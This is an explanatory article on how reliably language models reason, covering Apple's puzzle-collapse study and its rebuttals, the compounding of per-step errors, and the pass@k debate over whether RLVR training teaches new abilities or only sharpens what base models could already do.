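| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
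| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

The models had to write out every move. A program checked each one, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. For each puzzle size, the researchers took 25 answers from each model. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1.

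On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models scored higher on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on the largest.

The researchers also examined the solutions Claude tried in its chain of thought. On small puzzles, it often found the right solution early and kept writing. On medium ones, it found the right solution late, after several wrong attempts, and on the largest it never found the right solution.

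Reasoning models' chains of thought also grew with the size of the puzzle at first, then became shorter as the models approached the collapse, even though they were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The decline was steepest for o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that there was a basic limit to how far the models' reasoning could scale.

Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included a complete procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. This suggests that the models struggled mainly to carry out the steps, at least in Tower of Hanoi, where following the procedure requires no search.

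The puzzles are more open to memorisation than the study's design suggests. All four are well known, and small versions with solutions are easy to find online. Claude almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web. If so, some of Claude's success on Tower of Hanoi came from familiarity, though River Crossing also offers more choices at each move.

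### How small errors ruin long answers

To move n disks in Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2ⁿ − 1.

If a model gets each move right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it completes the puzzle with probability p raised to the number of moves. The table shows this probability for three values of p.

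| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost zero | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 4% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would usually solve the puzzle with eight disks but almost never with 12, even though its skill at each move is the same. Its score can therefore collapse without any sudden decline in its reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model completes.

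However, a constant error rate doesn't fully fit Apple's results. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 or 50, which implies an error rate of roughly 2% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but its score there was nearly perfect. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but sometimes failed before move 50 with 12. The models evidently made more errors per move on larger puzzles.

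*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found a possible reason. Its experiments gave models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their earlier ones. Larger models still showed this effect, but letting the model reason before each answer reduced it.

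*LEAD* (2026) also attributes many failures on long puzzles to execution rather than planning, and finds that splitting the task into smaller parts makes models more reliable. But if the task is split so far that the model handles each step in isolation, the model has no record of earlier steps and can't correct mistakes in them.

### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. It argued that the design of the experiments caused the collapse.

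One objection was that the longest answers exceed the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk puzzle needs roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk puzzle needs roughly 82,000, which is over the limit. Apple's revision dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which Lawsen acknowledges is well short of the limit.

Lawsen proposed instead that models cut long answers short on purpose. Someone else had repeated the test, and a model wrote that the pattern continued and that, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This could explain why chains of thought became shorter near the collapse, but not why a model made an illegal move 40 moves into a 255-move solution, or failed River Crossing puzzles that take only 11 moves.

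Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds three people can carry at most five pairs across safely. Apple had used that boat for six or more pairs and counted every answer as a failure. This was a serious mistake, and the revision removed those cases, though it calls them "less suitable" rather than impossible. The main result for this puzzle still holds, because the models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in a boat for two.

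In reply, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. The models therefore had the method for a puzzle that takes 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is little evidence of reasoning. The models may have recalled the program, but an earlier experiment by Shojaee's team had shown that supplying the method did not improve results, which also suggests that the models failed at carrying it out.

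Sampling may also cause errors in long runs, since a model sometimes picks a token other than the most likely one. For the revised paper, Apple's researchers had R1 always pick the most likely token. It then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with normal sampling it had solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but errors could still be compounding, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

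Later models do better on at least one of the puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed at Blocks World. Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning also grew longer in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the models in Apple's study started to write less once the puzzles became hard enough. The drop in effort was therefore probably specific to those models.

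Quanta Magazine contrasts the "collapse" with the gold medals that reasoning models won at the International Mathematical Olympiad a month later. The two results are compatible because an olympiad proof takes a few good ideas and perhaps a hundred steps, whereas solving Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 steps without an error but no new ideas.

### Right once and right every time

By late 2026 the leading models still failed at short, simple tasks, though rarely. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Humanity's First Exam*. The Google researchers wrote 136 easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a photo that have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each, 544 in total. They gave each of 18 models six attempts at every question.

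The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

| Model | Single attempt | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
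| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Some of this drop occurs because small chances of error compound, as they do in long answers. If Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six attempts, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

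The scores don't show that people are more reliable. The researchers kept only questions that at least three out of four people had solved, and even on those, individuals were right 91% of the time. Nobody tested whether people would get all the variants right repeatedly. The researchers also selected questions that were hard for AI, keeping only those that at least one of a panel of models had failed.

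About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which more reasoning did little to fix. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of vision questions on which it got all 16 answers right rose only from 67% to 70%. On mathematical and symbolic questions, that share rose from 55% to 98%, so written reasoning can make a model more consistent as well as more capable.

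### Telling unreliable execution from memorisation

A wrong answer on an altered problem can come from a stored solution or from a slip, and repeating the question helps to tell them apart. If the answer changes between attempts, the model probably slipped. A consistent wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have recalled a stored solution or may lack the skill. In one spatial puzzle from *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they nearly always solved the other three. The questions were new, so the models had not stored a wrong answer to that variant, and something about it must have been harder for them.

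A wrong answer that would be right for the original problem is better evidence of memorisation. Such answers made up fewer than 10% of the errors on MATH-Perturb's harder set for 15 of the 18 models, but o1-mini was one of the three exceptions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8% of wrong answers solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Another language model assigned those labels, so the share is approximate, but it suggests that even the newest models sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one asked.

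Researchers can also change how the model has to answer. Długosz and colleagues did this with the eight models that had done significantly worse on problems with new names and numbers. Phi-2's drop persisted when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt but disappeared when the model wrote code and a computer did the sums, which points to weak arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the model first listed the quantities in the problem, so it had probably been losing track of them. Only Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B behaved as if they were mainly repeating patterns from their training data.

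## Comparing a trained model with its starting model over many attempts

Tests on altered problems show what a model can do after training, but not what reinforcement learning added. RLVR might teach a model solutions it could not have produced before, or it might only make the model produce solutions more often that it could already produce occasionally. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening. To find out which happened, they give the trained model and its starting model hundreds of attempts at the same problems.

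### Success within k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model is right with probability p on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, because the chance of failing every time is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.006.

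In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n solutions, count the c correct ones and use this estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct solution. If 2 of 10 solutions are correct, 56 of the 120 sets of three contain neither, and pass@3 is 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simpler formula would give 49%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

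A model's benchmark score is its chance of solving a problem at least once, averaged over the problems, so two models can swap places as the number of attempts per problem grows. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of attempts, while the trained version solves 80 of them in 80% of attempts and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 64% to 2%. With 256, the base model leads by 99% to 80%.

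### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The main tests used six sets of mathematics problems. Other tests covered programming and mathematics with pictures, using starting models that had already had some fine-tuning.

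The trained models were ahead with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points on the 2024 AIME. The starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-style problems, and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

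| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss at 256 attempts came late in training. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on the new problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps lowered pass@256 by another 4 points. They raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so by then the model was probably overfitting to its 2,000 training problems. The researchers also compared six training algorithms, and three of them avoided the loss, finishing level with the base model's pass@256 on the new problems or slightly above it.

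Their more important claim is that training added no new solutions. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of them.

The base model also gave low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, which means that it assigned their tokens high probability on average. This is weaker evidence, partly because it comes from two AIME problems. Perplexity is also an average, so a 1,000-token solution can have low perplexity and still contain two or three decisive choices that the base model would hardly ever make.

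By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by fine-tuning on its solutions, beat its base model at every value of k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning from a stronger model, whereas the abilities of current RLVR models are "bounded by the base model". On the project's website, they say they do not claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model, and they leave open whether larger models and more data would change the result. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), from the team that had trained many of the models in the comparison, calls the effect of the training "not merely reranking, but rather a genuine enhancement".

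### Lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses uniformly at random has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of finding the right answer within 1,024 attempts, so we would expect it to "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems. Language models do not guess uniformly, but a base model whose wrong answers vary widely will find the right answer by luck more often than a trained model that keeps repeating the same few wrong answers. This alone could make the curves cross.

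Yue and colleagues considered whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base model also overtook the trained model on programming problems when given enough attempts. They also read the working behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without any working. The base model then had a sound solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six.

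Judging a model's working is difficult, as an example published by Yue and colleagues shows. The problem, from the 2024 AIME, gives ownership figures for four items in a town of 900 people and asks how many people own all four. Qwen2.5-7B needed the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900, which is 2,024, but wrote 1,924. It then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancelled, so it reached the correct answer, 73, and Yue and colleagues present the solution as correct. The errors may have cancelled by coincidence, or the model may have remembered the answer, since it could complete some 2024 AIME questions word for word.

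A dispute over four other AIME problems raises the same difficulty. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that their RLVR-trained model solved the problems within 64 attempts, while its starting model did not. Yue and colleagues replied that the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. Random guessing would, 99% of the time, find a given AIME answer within 5,120 attempts, so their case depends entirely on the sample solutions they published.

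### Requiring sound working

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed the measure to count an attempt only if both its working and its answer are correct. The formula for the estimate stays the same, but c becomes the number of attempts that meet both conditions. If a model reaches the right answer 12 times in 1,024 attempts, always by faulty working, its score on that problem at k = 1,024 falls from 100% to zero.

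They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO method. When they counted only final answers, the base model caught up as before. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC the two models differed little, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva the trained model did no better than the base model, perhaps because Minerva includes a lot of physics and the training had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

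A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the working in each solution several times. The result held whether the researchers required every verdict to be favourable or only one. They also read cases in which the judge had rejected all of a model's correct answers. However, a small judge can miss errors in a well-presented solution, and the trained model probably wrote more well-presented solutions than the starting model.

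Wen and colleagues also proved that GRPO makes sound working more likely, as long as sound working leads to the right answer more often than faulty working does. That condition usually holds, but the theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because sharpening would also make sound working more common. In their own training run, accuracy rose even on questions that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, but a model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt would still fail all 64 about half the time. On easier questions, nearly all of the trained model's answers were eventually correct, but a substantial share still rested on flawed reasoning.

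The programming results are harder to explain by luck. In a 2026 version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. The trained model stayed ahead on most of them, even at large k. Skywork-OR1, a model from another group, also stayed ahead on the newest version, and its entire lead at large k came from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had seen the curves cross on LiveCodeBench with other models, so the result seems to depend on the training as well as the test.

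### Longer training and combined skills

Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (May 2025) that the training in these studies may have been too short or too narrow. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had often covered only one subject and stopped before the model began to explore. *ProRL* reported that prolonged reinforcement learning let the model solve some problems that the starting model had failed despite extensive sampling. Liu's team also acknowledged a loss in pass@k, so their results don't show that training simply widened the range of problems the model can solve.

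Another approach is to teach a model separate skills and test whether reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings of letters. If f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, applying f and then g turns "cat" into "ttaacc". The model already knew the individual functions, and reinforcement learning taught it to apply combinations it had not seen. It could then handle longer combinations than it had practised, and the skill carried over to a different task whose basic steps it knew. Training it to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

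Other studies found that combining skills was harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but mostly failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practising skills separately may not teach a model to combine them, while practising combined tasks improved the separate skills too.

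*Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with Yuan's result. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts worked well if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model did not improve, although it could do each part alone. The starting difficulty may explain the disagreement. Yuan's model apparently practised on pairs of functions, whereas a model that fails every attempt at a three-part problem has no successful attempts to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of training problems can overcome this problem.

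### Shortcuts that the starting model almost never found

The strongest 2026 evidence for new ability comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe. They built a small artificial language so they would know everything the model had seen. Each rule replaces a short string with a single letter, for example "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They trained a transformer from scratch on chains of single replacements, then used GRPO to train it to reduce a long string to one target letter.

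An answer could have at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, even the shortest solution made of single replacements exceeded that limit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts. For example, it could replace "bae" with "a" in one step, which combines the two rules above. On the two hardest of the five levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

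The shortcuts developed gradually. The model first became better at single replacements, and valid combinations overtook them only after about 12,500 rounds of training. A second model, fine-tuned on its own successful attempts, stopped improving earlier and used many invalid shortcuts. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a successful attempt could contain an invalid step, which fine-tuning then trained the model to repeat. GRPO also trained on failed attempts, where invalid steps were more common.

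The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, using made-up names for the operations. They first fine-tuned the model to remove one operation at a time. It then rarely solved problems that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. It also learned to simplify "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X, which training had neither demonstrated nor required. It did this correctly in seven of nine circuits, so it had not just memorised a list of rewarded steps.

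This is good evidence that RLVR can teach a model a procedure it almost never used before training. However, the problems were hard only because of the length limit. With a higher limit, the starting model could in principle have solved them one step at a time, so training taught it a shorter method for a task it already understood.

A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. Yue and colleagues point out on their website that training can draw millions of samples, so it might find a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, but would almost certainly miss one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen solutions that a test with 1,024 attempts would probably miss, and then combine them into others that the starting model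 would never have reached in a single attempt.

### The 2026 case for sharpening

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared 18 training runs from two base models. Independent runs from the same base model tended to learn to solve the same problems, but these problems differed between the two base models. If models mainly found new methods by chance during training, we would expect more variation between runs. But the pattern also fits a model that learns something new wherever it was already close to a solution.

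In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed one small model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 stages of RLVR on grade-school problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They planted arithmetic errors in the model's working and found that a probe could detect them from its activations about equally well at every stage, so training had not given the model a clearer internal signal of a mistake. They take this as evidence of sharpening. However, the earliest version they tested had already had 200 steps of RLVR, so they had no comparison with the model before RLVR. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, where Yue's results would predict a fall, but this was a difference of only three problems out of 128.

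*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found more change inside other models. It identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end. But most features that training strengthened were already present in the base model.

If training only sharpened the base model, sampling that favours solutions to which the base model already gives a high probability should produce the same gain without training. According to Bangera and Gupta, a 2025 study by Karan and Du matched RLVR's results this way. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried it with Qwen3-4B and could not consistently reproduce the gain on AIME problems. It also found that training made the solutions less varied, reducing the average number of different openings among 16 solutions to a problem from 15.6 to 3.2.

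### Why "already reachable" does not mean "memorised"

A base model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts may have solved it by reasoning. It may seldom use a suitable method, or use one often but usually make a mistake. Wen and colleagues found that the base model could produce sound solutions, including some to contest problems newer than its training data. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly attributes its model's success to a base model that could already produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

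The comparison doesn't rule out memorisation either. A model may have stored a published solution that it rarely retrieves, and training could make it retrieve the solution every time. Pass@k would look the same if training had made the model's reasoning more reliable instead, so researchers still need new problems to tell recall from reasoning. For example, Wu and colleagues tested models on newly generated arithmetic, where recall of exact answers can't explain the gains from correct rewards. A large gain in pass@1 can also come from very little new information, as in the best of Mao's random-reward runs.

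### What greater reliability is worth

Most people ask a model a question once, so they will almost always get a wrong answer at 2% accuracy and usually get a right one at 80%. For a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, a model needs 228 attempts at 2% accuracy and three at 80%. Someone then has to find the correct answer among the 228, which is easy if a program can test each one and very hard if each is a ten-page proof. A majority vote would help only if no wrong answer was more common than the right one. In a talk on their paper, Yue and colleagues themselves call RLVR "highly useful in practice".

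Greater reliability on short problems can also let a model solve longer ones. Suppose a task consists of three short problems in a row, and training raises a model's accuracy on each from 2% to 80%. Its chance of completing the task rises from 1 in 125,000 to 51%. The starting model would nearly always fail the task in a pass@1,024 test, so the same training would count as greater reliability on the short problems and as a new ability on the longer task.

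### How far the results carry over

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the controlled studies of combined skills use artificial tasks. In their talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a larger and stronger model from the French company Mistral that learned to reason through RLVR alone. Magistral Medium was close to the leading models of mid-2025 but is far behind those of late 2026.

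Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on o1 or o3, because OpenAI hasn't released the starting model for either. Training on those systems was also much longer and more varied than 450 steps on 2,000 problems. That could widen the range of problems a model can solve, as Liu and colleagues argue, or narrow it further, as in Yue's longest run. The research-level proofs of 2026 don't show which effect occurred, because nobody has published how often the base models behind them could have found the same arguments.
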